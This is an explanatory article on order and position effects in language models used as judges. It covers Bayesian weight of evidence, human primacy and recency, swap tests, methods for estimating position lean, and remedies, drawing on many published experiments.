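# Do language models judge by the evidence or by how it is presented? Experiments that tell the two apart

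## What it means for a judgment to follow the evidence

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on a great deal of it. People now use these models to give verdicts as well as to write. In the most common arrangement, called "LLM-as-a-judge", one language model evaluates another's output. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) describes this evaluation as typically using a rubric that covers properties such as correctness, relevance and coherence. The same model can also rule on a factual claim, compare two job candidates or decide which of two conflicting reports is right. In all these roles the model acts as a judge, whether its verdict is a choice, a score, a probability or a ruling.

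*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives sample instructions for the usual judging formats. In pointwise scoring, the judge receives one response and rates it, for example from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it receives two responses and picks the better one. In reference-guided scoring, it also receives a model answer, which helps on factual questions where the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) adds listwise judging, in which the judge receives a list of candidates together.

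The results matter because judges supply scores for public leaderboards and, as Yagubyan notes in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), help to train reward models, whose scores guide the training of new language models. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) points to hundreds of documented deployments in industry. Judges are attractive because no human has to read all the answers, but for the same reason their mistakes can go unnoticed for a long time.

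Suppose an insurer's clerk has to decide whether a grey van dented a car. A neighbour says she saw the van reverse into the car at four o'clock. A colleague of the van's driver says the van was at the depot all afternoon. The clerk learns what each witness claims, who they are and how they could know, whichever statement comes first. This is the evidence content, the information in the input that bears on which verdict is correct. The order of the statements is part of the presentation structure, as are the typeface, the headings, the padding and the labels "Statement A" and "Statement B". All of these can change while the evidence content stays the same. If the clerk blames the van after reading the statements in one order and clears it after reading them in the other, that is an order effect, a change in the verdict that comes only from rearranging the same material.

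Whether a change in presentation should matter to the verdict depends on the question the judge is asked. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, give the example of a text rewritten in a different register. The correct verdict stays the same if the judge is asked whether the text claims more than its evidence supports, but if the judge is asked to assess tone, the rewrite has changed what is being judged.

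### When order should not matter

Qiao and Lagnado say in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (2025) that fact-finders in criminal trials should ideally reach similar conclusions whichever side's evidence they hear first. The mathematical reason is Bayes' rule, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief given new evidence.

The rule is simplest in odds. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 2/3 means odds of 2, or "2 to 1 on". Each item of evidence has a likelihood ratio: the probability of finding that item if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the hypothesis is false. Multiply the prior odds by the likelihood ratio and the result is the new odds. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

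log-odds after both items = prior log-odds + log(ratio of item 1) + log(ratio of item 2)

The order in which the items are added does not change the sum. But the formula assumes that the two items are independent given the hypothesis, and also given its negation. In the case of the car, this means that if the clerk already knew whether the van did it, hearing one witness would not help the clerk predict what the other would say.

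The logarithm of the ratio is called the weight of evidence. Alan Turing needed a unit for it when he was breaking codes in the Second World War, and he named the unit the ban and a tenth of it the deciban. Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, recalls that the name came from Banbury, the town where the sheets on which the codebreakers entered their weights were printed. Good, who was Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, thought that a deciban or half a deciban was about the smallest change in the weight of evidence that people can perceive. One deciban raises a probability from 50% to roughly 56%.

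Suppose the clerk starts with even odds that the van is to blame. If the van is to blame, the neighbour's statement is four times as probable as it would be otherwise (a ratio of 4, or about +6 decibans), and the colleague's is half as probable (a ratio of 1/2, or about −3 decibans).

| Reading order | Start | After one statement | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour, then colleague | 0 decibans, probability 1/2 | +6 decibans, odds 4, probability 4/5 | +3 decibans, odds 2, probability 2/3 |
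| Colleague, then neighbour | 0 decibans, probability 1/2 | −3 decibans, odds 1/2, probability 1/3 | +3 decibans, odds 2, probability 2/3 |

The halfway points differ a lot, but the endpoints are the same. Percentage points are a poor measure of what each statement contributed. The neighbour's statement moves the probability by 30 points in one row and 33 in the other, but its weight is 6 decibans in both. Good gives a sharper example in *Weight of Evidence*. Moves from 1/2 to 3/4 and from 3/4 to certainty both add a quarter to the probability, but nobody would call them equally well supported.

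An ideal reasoner's final belief never depends on reading order as such, even when the items are not independent. Suppose a second neighbour only repeats what the first one told him. Whichever statement is read first adds +6 and the other adds nothing, so the total is +6 in either order. When the items are independent, each one also has a fixed weight, whatever else the reader has already seen.

### When order does carry information

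The order of events can matter to a judgment. If a note from nine o'clock puts a parcel in the warehouse and a note from noon puts it on the lorry, anyone asked where the parcel is now should go by the noon note, because it records the later event. The times on the notes establish which event came later, so the answer should be the same whichever note is read first. The order of presentation can matter when one statement replies to another. A reader who sees "That photograph is from last year" before the claim it answers may not know what it is about.

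An item's position in a list can also be a hint about its quality. Search engines put what they rate best at the top, so a reader who knows nothing else has some reason to favour the first result. Shuffling the items at random removes that reason, but a judge that isn't told about the shuffling might still treat the order as a ranking. Its preference for earlier items would then be more a mistake about the situation than a failure to weigh evidence. A fair test therefore includes an explanation of how the items were ordered, or at least uses material that nobody would mistake for a ranked list. It also has to separate when an event happened from where it appears in the text. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) does this by varying the two independently.

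### Primacy and recency in people

People often fall short of the ideal because the order of the evidence affects their judgment. Psychologists call the effect primacy when early information has the stronger influence on the final judgment, and recency when late information does. The standard account of both is Hogarth and Einhorn's 1992 belief-adjustment model, in which a person starts from an opinion and shifts it as each item arrives. Early items have too much influence if the shifts are too small, and late items do if the shifts are too large. According to Qiao and Lagnado's summary, the model predicts primacy for short, simple tasks if people answer once at the end, and recency if they answer after every item. For complex tasks such as a criminal case, it predicts recency either way, because people who cannot hold everything in mind update as they go. *Order effects in belief updating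 with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) supported part of this by finding recency whenever items conflicted, and training did not eliminate it. Qiao and Lagnado gave 159 people four items of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. Participants who gave a judgment after every item put the probability of guilt at 67% on average when the prosecution came last and at 48% when the defence did. Participants who gave a judgment only after each complete set showed no order effect, contrary to the model's prediction for complex cases.

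To show recency in the dented car example, a clerk need only halve the weight of everything read so far whenever a new statement arrives. If the neighbour's statement comes first, its +6 decibans shrink to +3, and the colleague's −3 cancels them, leaving a probability of 50%. If the colleague's statement comes first, its −3 shrinks to −1.5, and adding the neighbour's +6 gives +4.5 decibans, or about 74%. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* derives recency from this habit of discounting prior beliefs.

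Its model also implies that a reader who exaggerates every new item by the same factor, but gives the earlier belief its full weight, shows no order effect. If the clerk counts both statements about the van double, the total is +6 decibans, a probability of 80%, in either order. The clerk is overconfident, but reordering the statements would not reveal this.

### Invariance and sensitivity

A verdict that follows the evidence must stay the same when a change doesn't affect the correct verdict (invariance) and must change when the correct verdict does (sensitivity). Chen and colleagues give each judge a separate score for each property. They credit the idea to Ribeiro and colleagues, who had proposed it for language models that perform other tasks.

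A judge can easily pass either test without judging anything. One that answers "A" to every pairwise question gives the same verdict when the two answers are reformatted, lengthened or corrected for spelling, so it counts as perfectly invariant even though nothing in the text influences it. Chen and colleagues compare such a judge to a thermometer stuck at one reading. Swapping the two answers would expose this judge, since the correct letter changes when the answers trade places. But a judge that rules "supported" on every factual claim gives the same verdict even when the evidence is completely reshuffled, and only a change in the content of the evidence will expose it. A judge whose verdict flips at any edit has the opposite defect. It gets full marks for sensitivity, even though correcting a comma changes its verdict just as adding a confession would.

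The size of an edit doesn't show whether it changes the substance or only the presentation. Changing "in this river basin" to "in all river basins" means the claim needs far more evidence, while an editor can rewrite a whole paragraph without changing its claim. The test's designer therefore has to know, or find out, the right answer before and after the edit.

### Matched pairs, counterbalancing and repeat noise

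Both tests use matched pairs, which are pairs of inputs that differ only in the feature being tested. Two files on the dented car that give the same statements in opposite orders test the effect of order. Two files that differ only in whether the neighbour stood ten or two hundred metres away test the effect of that piece of evidence. A judge that follows the evidence should judge the first two files the same way, and may well judge the second two differently.

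Language models suit this method unusually well because an experimenter can send each version to a model as a separate request, with no trace of the other. A person cannot unread a file, so Good could only advise people to imagine that the evidence had arrived in some other order. The hard part is changing only the presentation. Swapping two statements can make "as the previous witness said" refer to the wrong person, and turning a paragraph into bullet points can remove a "because", along with a step of the argument.

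In a pairwise comparison, one answer has to come first, and the order can affect the verdict. Suppose a judge has a position bias, a systematic tendency to favour the answer in a given position, and picks the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time. If an experimenter always puts answer X first, X will win 60% of its comparisons with equally good answers, and the experimenter may conclude that X is better. Counterbalancing, which means showing every item equally often in every position, prevents this error. X then wins 60% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, or 50% overall. The judge is still biased in every comparison, but the bias no longer favours X on average. To measure the bias, the experimenter has to keep the results for the two orders separate.

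Repeat noise is how often a judge changes its verdict when it receives the identical input again. Language models normally pick each next word partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. Some noise remains even at temperature 0, which Yagubyan attributes to the systems that run the model, such as how a provider batches requests and rounds numbers. Two identical runs in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) agreed on about 93 to 97% of labels, and *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports that the leading models depart from their baseline verdict in 2 to 9% of identical repeats.

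These figures are the baseline that any other effect has to exceed. If a judge changes 7% of its verdicts on identical input and 9% when the order changes, the 9% is weak evidence of an order effect, unless the changes mostly go in one direction, which noise alone would not produce. *Historical Backtesting* found an effect well above this baseline when the judge's instructions were reworded without changing their meaning. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two sets of labels match perfectly and 0 when they match no better than chance, was at least 0.90 between identical runs and about 0.7 between the two wordings.

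Random noise in a model's verdicts is easy to confuse with the effect of answer order. Yagubyan had two small OpenAI models each judge 29 pairs of answers 50 times at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair went against the majority for that pair. The pairs were deliberately close in quality, which made the test hard. But the order of the two answers also varied at random from trial to trial, and one of the models favoured the first answer shown on 21 of the 29 questions. Some of the disagreement is therefore probably due to order and the rest to noise, but the 13.6% figure doesn't show how much is due to each. A cleaner design repeats each order several times and compares the variation within each order with the difference between the two orders.

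A judge with low noise can still be biased. Norman and colleagues point out that a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly consistent, and they found two judges in actual use that were very highly repeatable but had a strong position bias.

All of these methods work on inputs and outputs. Repeating a matched pair often enough can show that a given feature of the input changes the verdict, for that judge and that kind of material, but it does not reveal the process inside the model. A model might favor the first of two statements because early text has more influence on everything it computes afterwards, or because its training text tended to put the better item first, and the verdicts would look the same either way. Zhang and colleagues borrow distinctions from the psychology of judgment to design their measurements, without assuming that language models share the human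 mechanisms. "Primacy" in a language model therefore describes a pattern in its verdicts, and using the word does not imply that Hogarth and Einhorn's explanation of the human pattern applies.

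## Swapping two answers: the basic order test

The simplest order experiment uses one question, two answers and two separate requests to the judge. In the first request, the judge reads answer A, then answer B, and picks the better one or calls a tie. The second request is the same except that B comes first. A verdict of "the first one" therefore means A in the first request and B in the second, so the experimenter works out which answer, if either, each verdict favored before classifying the pair of verdicts.

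| Winner when A is first | Winner when B is first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | Consistent, A is better |
| B | B | Consistent, B is better |
| Tie | Tie | Consistent tie |
| A | B | Always first |
| B | A | Always second |
| Tie in one order, a winner in the other | | Half-tie |

The swap rate is the share of pairs outside the three consistent rows. Some authors call it the flip rate, inconsistency or swap error, and they differ in how they treat half-ties, so published rates are not always comparable.

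Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) established the usual form of this test in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. MT-Bench is their set of 80 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-4 compared two chatbots' advice on business etiquette in Japan. It preferred GPT-3.5's answer when that came first, calling it more detailed and wider in range. With the order swapped, it preferred Vicuna-13B's answer for much the same reasons. A judge's written explanation is therefore weak evidence that the content decided the verdict.

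To measure the effect, they had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question twice and showed three judges the resulting pairs of very similar answers. The small remainder in each row is unusable output.

| Judge (2023) | Consistent | Always first | Always second |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

The test was deliberately hard, and Zheng and colleagues say that even people could not always tell the answers apart. On answers from different chatbots, GPT-4 was consistent for 67.5% of pairs comparing GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1, which was close in quality, and for 98.8% of pairs comparing GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B.

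Swapping two answers can also swap their names. The judge's instructions called the answers "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", and whichever answer came first was named "Assistant A". Much of Claude-v1's apparent bias toward the first position was a bias toward that name. When the experimenters renamed the assistants, the share of cases in which Claude-v1 chose the first answer in both orders fell from 75.0% to 11.2%, and the share in which it chose the second in both orders rose to 28.7%.

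### Separating the content from the place

Suppose an experimenter sends one pair to a judge 100 times in each order. Answer A wins 80 times when it comes first and 40 times when it comes second. A model with two numbers describes this:

P(A chosen when first) = s(q + b)

P(A chosen when second) = s(q − b)

Here s is the logistic function, s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns log-odds back into a probability. The number q is the judge's preference for A's content over B's, and b is its lean toward the first place. A negative b is a lean toward the second. Taking log-odds of the two results gives

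q + b = ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39

q − b = ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ −0.41

Half the sum is q ≈ 0.49, and half the difference is b ≈ 0.90. Without its lean toward the first answer, this judge would choose A 62% of the time, because s(0.49) is 0.62. If it rated the two answers equally, it would choose the first one 71% of the time. In Turing's unit, content contributes about 2.1 decibans and position about 3.9, so the judge chooses A less than half the time when A comes second.

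A single order cannot separate q from b. The 80% alone would fit a judge with q = 1.39 and no lean, or a judge with no preference and b = 1.39. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, prove this for an equivalent model and check it on simulated judges whose lean they had set. With both orders, their estimates of the lean settled at 0.01 for the unbiased judge and 1.40 for one built to favour the answer shown first, but with one order the estimate stayed far from the true value. They also detected systematic order effects in real verdicts on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries that people had scored.

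The swap rate is a poor substitute for b. If the two verdicts are independent draws, the judge in the example picks the first answer in both orders in 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of swap tests and the second answer in both orders in 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%, so its swap rate is 56%. The next table compares this case with two others.

| Case | A wins when first | A wins when second | Always first | Always second | Swap rate |
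|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close pair, lean (q = 0.49, b = 0.90) | 80% | 40% | 48% | 8% | 56% |
| Clear pair, same lean (q = 3, b = 0.90) | 98% | 89% | 11% | 2% | 12% |
| Equal pair, no lean (q = 0, b = 0) | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

The first two rows describe the same judge with the same lean, and only the difficulty of the pair has changed. The judge in the last row has no lean at all. It tosses a coin, and its swap rate is nearly as high as in the first row. A high rate can thus come from a strong position lean, from close calls or from repeat noise, usually from some mixture of them. (Whether position only settles ties or can also override a real preference is a further question, which the experiments with résumés and paint colours take up.)

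The always-first and always-second shares are more useful when reported separately. Their ratio is 6 in both of the first two rows. In this model the ratio equals e^(2b) whatever q is, because the content preference cancels when one set of odds is divided by the other. GPT-4's shares on MT-Bench, 30.0% and 5.0%, also have a ratio of 6, so its lean was about 0.90. This estimate is rough, because the judges could call ties and two verdicts from a nearly deterministic judge are not independent draws.

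The preference for one position can also vary by subject. In MT-Bench's breakdown, the judge picked whichever answer came first in 60% of humanities comparisons and whichever came second in 4%. For mathematics the figures were 4% and 10%, which weakly suggests a preference for the second answer, though the number of cases was small.

Published metrics measure different parts of this. *Judging the Judges*, by Shi, Ma and colleagues, scores 15 judges separately on repetition stability, position consistency and preference fairness, which concerns whether a judge favors the first or the second answer. Norman and colleagues report the flip rate and what they call position bias, which is how far one position's share of wins is from 50% when every pair appears in both orders. The judge in the worked example picks the first answer 70% of the time, so its position bias would be 0.20.

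### How newer judges do

The 2023 figures describe models long since superseded. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the swap test on 1,120 pairs of answers with three small or inexpensive models. Verdicts were inconsistent for 76.2% of pairs with Llama3-8B-Instruct, 44.4% with Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 25.3% with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. They count half-ties as inconsistent and call these rates positional bias, but acknowledge that their main metric, which counts the same failures, also captures random variation.

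A judge with three possible verdicts and no preference for either position is least consistent when it picks at random, and even then its two verdicts match a third of the time. Noise alone therefore cannot make the verdicts differ more than about 67% of the time, so Llama's 76.2% must include a real effect of order. The other two rates are low enough that noise alone could explain them.

Repeated runs give further evidence that the Qwen model's inconsistency is not just random noise. Feng and colleagues repeated their whole benchmark of 650 questions, with 15 pairs of answers per question, ten times. The variance of the overall inconsistency score was 2.2 in a million. It would be roughly ten times as large if each of the 9,750 pairs had an independent 44% chance of being inconsistent in each run, so mostly the same pairs fail each time.

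Stronger models are also less consistent when the comparisons are harder. Six models of very different ability wrote the answers in the easy version of the benchmark, while Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote all six in the hard version. Inconsistency was about 200% higher on the hard version, where the best judges, Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5, failed on nearly a quarter of cases. Human judges were inconsistent on up to a third of the complex pairs, so some of these comparisons may have no stable answer.

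In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 258 conversations and made versions of each chatbot answer with the same advertisement placed before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. Eight judges, among them GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3, compared the versions two at a time on questions such as which read more naturally and which was better overall. Each judge saw each pair in both orders, with the text unchanged, and made an error if it did not choose the same version, or a tie, both times. The mean error rate was 31.40%, and the lowest for any judge was 24.36%. The mean was 28.93% when the advertisement carried a "sponsored" label and 33.87% when it did not. Each order was run only once, so these rates include any inconsistency the judges would have shown if they had seen the same order twice.

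Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, including the frontier models of April 2026, and found much less position bias. On MT-Bench, it was 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.038 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.083 for GPT-5.4. Across all the judges, it ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for the small Qwen 3 8B, which is about the level of the worked example. Larger, more expensive models were not always less biased, since GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.013, lower than GPT-5.4. The models ran at temperature 0 with their built-in reasoning switched off, so some might behave differently in their usual configuration.

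Claude Opus 4.6 thus had almost no net lean in one experiment and a swap error of at least 24% in the other. These results are compatible because the advertisement pairs were far closer than most MT-Bench pairs, and half-ties counted as errors. A net figure can also hide leans in opposite directions on different questions. Yagubyan found this in GPT-4.1-mini, which favoured the first answer on 17 of 29 questions, an unremarkable split. But when each question was considered separately, its verdicts leaned significantly toward one position or the other on 24 of the 29.

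Harder material raised the flip rate for most judges in Norman and colleagues' experiment, but not for the best judges. The median rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, whose items have objectively correct answers. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 7.7% to 25.3%. The rate fell by about two fifths for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

More recent models continue the improvement, at least on translation. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (October 2026) compares judges of machine translations. For Chinese, Gemini-3.5-Flash had a disagreement score of 12.6 when the order of the translations was swapped, against 51.4 for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Letting the newer model reason before its verdict made little difference to its overall quality as a judge.

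### What the usual remedies repair

The simplest remedy is to ask the judge to ignore the order, as Zheng and colleagues' standard instructions already did. With a shorter version that left out both this request and the request for an explanation, GPT-4's consistency fell only from 65.0% to 62.5%, or by two questions out of 80. Adding three worked examples of good judgments raised consistency to 77.5%. But the same examples shifted GPT-3.5's bias from the first answer to the second, and GPT-4's agreement with human raters stayed about the same.

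In their own experiments, Zheng and colleagues had the judge compare each pair of answers twice, swapping the order, and counted a disagreement as a tie. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey of the field, describes the wide use of this rule in producing training data. An answer must win in both positions, so a judge that always picks the first answer produces only ties. The remaining wins may still be undeserved, because a judge that chooses at random will pick the same winner twice in about half of all pairs.

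The rule also discards many of a judge's verdicts. The judge in the worked example would declare A the winner 32% of the time, B 12% and a tie 56%, although it has a definite preference for A. *WARP* (2026) applied the rule to a panel of five judges and recorded ties in 46% of Claude Sonnet 4's comparisons. When the judges chose a winner, they agreed with one another 85 to 100% of the time. *WARP* treats a high tie rate as a sign of strong position bias, but Norman and colleagues measured a lean of only 0.008 for the same model on other material, so many of those ties may have been close calls.

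A tie that the rule creates is different from a tie that the judge declares. Zhang, Meng and colleagues show that no number of forced choices between A and B can reveal how often the evaluator considers them equal. A swap test should therefore let the judge answer "tie" and record those answers separately.

Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls, but *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) describes a possible way to make fewer. It trained a simple linear predictor on the internal activations of four judges, recorded while each judge read a pair in one order. The predictor identified which verdicts would flip better than predictors without access to the activations. If this holds up in wider use, evaluators could make the second call only for pairs that seem likely to flip. The result also suggests that flips are not pure chance, since activations from the first reading help predict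 them.

**Averaging the two orders.** An evaluator can instead average out the effect of order, either by judging each pair in both orders and counting each verdict as half a win, or by randomizing the order over many pairs. In *AgentLens* (2026), where judges compared the work of coding agents, swapping the order did not change which agent any of the five average scores favored, in either a close comparison or a lopsided one. This is reassuring for ranking two agents, but much less so for relying on individual verdicts.

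Averaging keeps the direction of the judge's preference but shrinks it. In the worked example, the average is (80% + 40%)/2 = 60%, a little below the 62% that the judge would give without a lean. If the lean were 3 instead of 0.90, answer A would win 97% of the time in first place and 8% in second, and the average would be 52%, so a real preference would look like a near-tie.

**Estimating the lean and subtracting it.** *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) avoids the shrinkage by fitting the two-number model itself, with one score per answer or system and one lean per judge. Davidson and Beaver had added an order term to paired-comparison models in 1977. The fit doesn't require the judge to see every pair in both orders. Suppose a judge sees A before B, B before C, and C before A. A's advantage over B, B's over C and C's over A sum to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted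 once. The lean, b, enters all three comparisons with the same sign, so the three log-odds add up to 3b.

Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges in both orders. In a stress test with five order-sensitive judges, they swapped the order of only 5% of comparisons and added eight artificial judges that responded to position alone. Predictions of human votes stayed stable when the model included a term for order, but got markedly worse when the method pooled the verdicts and ignored order. The model assumes that each judge's position bias is constant, which the contrast between humanities and mathematics on MT-Bench puts in doubt.

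**Training on swapped pairs.** The remedies so far do not retrain the judge. *JudgeLM* (2023) criticises judging twice as a compromise that doubles the time without making the judge more reliable. It instead adds a swapped copy of a training pair to the training data, with the scores swapped to match. The same answer is then better in both copies, so favouring a position does not help the model in training. The scores came from GPT-4, though, so the swapped copy repeats any mistake GPT-4 made about the content.

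### Consistent and still wrong

Removing the effect of order leaves the judge's own preference q, and q can be mistaken. Mathematics was among the most consistent subjects on MT-Bench, with 86% of verdicts unchanged when the answers were swapped. Yet when Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten mathematics questions, with the answers in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. One question was about the total price of some books. GPT-4 correctly listed the parts as $100, $90 and $90, then accepted an answer that gave the total as $295. When asked to solve the problem by itself, it got $280. Swapping the answers could not have reduced the 14 failures, but including a reference solution in the instructions cut them to 3.

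The advertisement experiment shows the same gap when judges are compared with human taste. Ai and colleagues used a model with an order term to estimate each judge's preference for four placements, as shares that add up to 1. For unlabelled advertisements, human readers gave the end of the answer a share of 0.281 and preferred a late position inside the answer, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave the end 0.688. The best of the eight judges predicted only about half of the human verdicts on these advertisements, with three options to choose from. Training on human comparisons raised a small model, Qwen3-8B, from 36.5% to 55.8% on the same task, ahead of all eight judges and their majority vote.

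## Résumés and paint colours: tie-breaking or distorted preference

A judge that always picks the first of two options may have no preference between them, in which case position only breaks a tie. Or it may prefer one option but pick the other when it is listed first, in which case position has overridden a preference based on content.

In the two-number model from the swap test, a single verdict in each order can't distinguish tie-breaking from distorted preference. At temperature 0 a judge gives its more probable answer, so its verdicts depend only on the signs of q + b and q − b. If the lean b is larger than the content preference q, the first option wins in both orders. A judge with b = 0.90 therefore gives the same verdicts whether it has no content preference (q = 0) or a preference of q = 0.8.

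In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) set out to distinguish tie-breaking from distorted preference. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, three models from 2024 that newer ones have since replaced. In one task, the model acted as a hiring manager and chose the stronger of two candidates. GPT-4o-mini had written the résumés, for mechanical engineers, nurses, journalists and estate agents, at four levels of quality from "best" to "weak". In the other task, the model chose the better of two paint colours for a child's room. The colours also came in four levels, from ones like Soft Sky Blue down to ones like Onyx. Colours have no gender or career, so little besides their names and positions can influence the choice. Every pair appeared in both orders, at temperatures from 0 to 1.

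At temperature 0, each model picked the same position at least 98% of the time at every level of colour. This is weak evidence about colours in general, because Yin and colleagues had selected pairs in which the model did not consistently prefer either colour.

Which position the models favoured depended on the quality of the options. The table gives the share of choices that went to the first of two same-gender candidates at temperature 1.

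| Model | Best | Good | Mediocre | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 23% | 3% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63% | 11% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 82% | 83% | 8% | 0% |

With colours, too, models favoured the first option when the options were good and the second when they were poor. Yin and colleagues repeated the colour task with a larger, newer model, Claude 4 Sonnet, which chose the first colour 91% of the time at the top quality level and 16%, 4% and 2% of the time at the levels below. With three options, models sometimes favoured the middle one when the options were poorer. GPT-4o-mini always chose the middle of three plain colours at temperature 0.

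The colour evidence for this pattern is weak because each model was tested on only one pair per level. If the pattern holds, though, it is another reason to doubt DIAL's assumption that each judge has a constant lean.

### Preferences hidden at temperature 0

Yin and colleagues look for a preference separate from the position effect by comparing how often the model chooses an option at the two temperatures, giving both orders equal weight.

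| Option A's share at temperature 0 | Option A's share at temperature 1 | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| About 100% | Above 50% | Robust preference for A |
| About 50% | Above 50% | Fragile preference for A |
| About 50% | 50% | Indifference |

The paper uses an invented example to show how option order can hide a preference. Suppose a model values option A at 5 and option B at 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. At temperature 0, A wins when it comes first (5.2 against 5.1) and B wins when it comes first (5.3 against 5). Across both orders, each option gets half the choices, as if the model were indifferent.

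We can represent the higher temperature by adding random noise, spread evenly between −0.4 and 0.4, to the first option's value. When A comes first, it wins if the noise is above −0.1, which has probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. When B comes first, it wins if the noise is above −0.3, which has probability 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. Over both orders, B gets 62.5% of the choices and A gets 37.5%. Without the noise, the bonus for coming first split the choices evenly and hid the preference for B.

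In the real experiment, each model made 600 choices per pair at temperature 1. For colours, eight of the twelve combinations of model and level showed a statistically significant preference. Llama 3 8B clearly preferred hot pink to burgundy (65% of choices), and Claude 3 Haiku clearly preferred pale linen to oyster (64%) and black to hot pink (61%). In the other nine pairs, neither colour was chosen more than 56% of the time. Five of the eight significant results would remain significant after a standard correction for running twelve tests. For résumés, five of twelve pairs showed a significant preference, and the largest split was 66 to 34.

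Position therefore overrode a definite preference in a few pairs, but in most it decided between options the model rated almost equally. The line between a fragile preference and indifference also depends on the number of trials. With 600 choices, a 54% share is just about significant, and with many more, a 51% share would be.

Yin and colleagues conclude that order effects can make a model select an inferior option, where "inferior" means the option that the same model chooses less often at temperature 1. There is no correct choice between black and hot pink, and no independent assessor ranked the two résumés in each pair. The model also answered the colour question by writing the colour's name, so a bias towards writing one name would look the same as a preference for that colour. The résumé test is better protected against this problem because each of the two candidates' names appeared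 equally often on each résumé.

### Is the frequency at temperature 1 the true preference?

Temperature works by dividing the log-odds between possible next words. If one word decides the answer, the judge's log-odds for A become (q + b)/T when A comes first and (q − b)/T when it comes second. For the judge in the earlier worked example, with q = 0.49 and b = 0.90, this gives:

| Temperature | A wins when first | A wins when second | Average |
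|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 45% | 56% |
| 1 | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 31% | 62% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 16% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 2% | 51% |

A is ahead at every temperature above zero, so the temperature affects only the apparent strength of the preference, not its direction. As the temperature drops, the average rises and then falls. Temperature 1 is special in this model only in that the model then samples from its unaltered probabilities.

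Yin and colleagues suggest that if a model chooses one option in a pair 60% of the time and one option in another pair 80% of the time, it has a stronger preference in the second pair. That follows only if the lean is similar in both pairs, because a larger lean pulls the average closer to 50%.

A large enough lean toward one position hides the preference. In the invented example, raising the bonus from 0.2 to 0.6 makes the first option win every time despite the noise, so the split across both orders returns to 50–50 although B is still worth more. This may also have happened with Claude 3 Haiku. When it compared the two mediocre résumés or the two weak ones, it chose the second candidate at least 99% of the time, even at temperature 1. Its choices within each pair split 50–50, which the definitions count as indifference, but with so strong a lean the test had almost no chance of detecting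 a preference.

Other experiments support the view that temperature affects the strength of a measured preference more than its direction. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B made counterbalanced choices between 15 countries on six traits. Its overall rankings were nearly the same at every temperature from 0 to 1, with correlations of at least 0.976. Changing the context of the choice had a larger effect. At temperature 1, 22 of 60 comparisons between contexts showed a significant shift, so a ranking from one context is hardly the model's "true" preference either. *BiasBusters* (2025), which studied how models choose between software tools, found that higher temperatures softened extreme preferences but left the overall pattern similar.

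Raising the temperature doesn't reliably remove the position effect either. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested six judges that picked a score from a list, and their bias toward certain positions in the list stayed flat as the temperature rose from 0 to 1.

*PriceBench* (Kireyev 2026) is the hardest test of the method so far. It had 28 models choose between real New York hotels, with the options shown in both orders. The options often differed a great deal. In one pair, a three-star hotel cost $148 a night and a four-star hotel $281. Five small open models still chose the hotel listed first 88 to 100% of the time at temperature 0, and four of them still did at temperature 0.7. The fifth, Qwen3 0.6B, dropped to 52%, but price and quality explained almost none of its choices, so the added randomness had weakened its position bias without revealing a preference.

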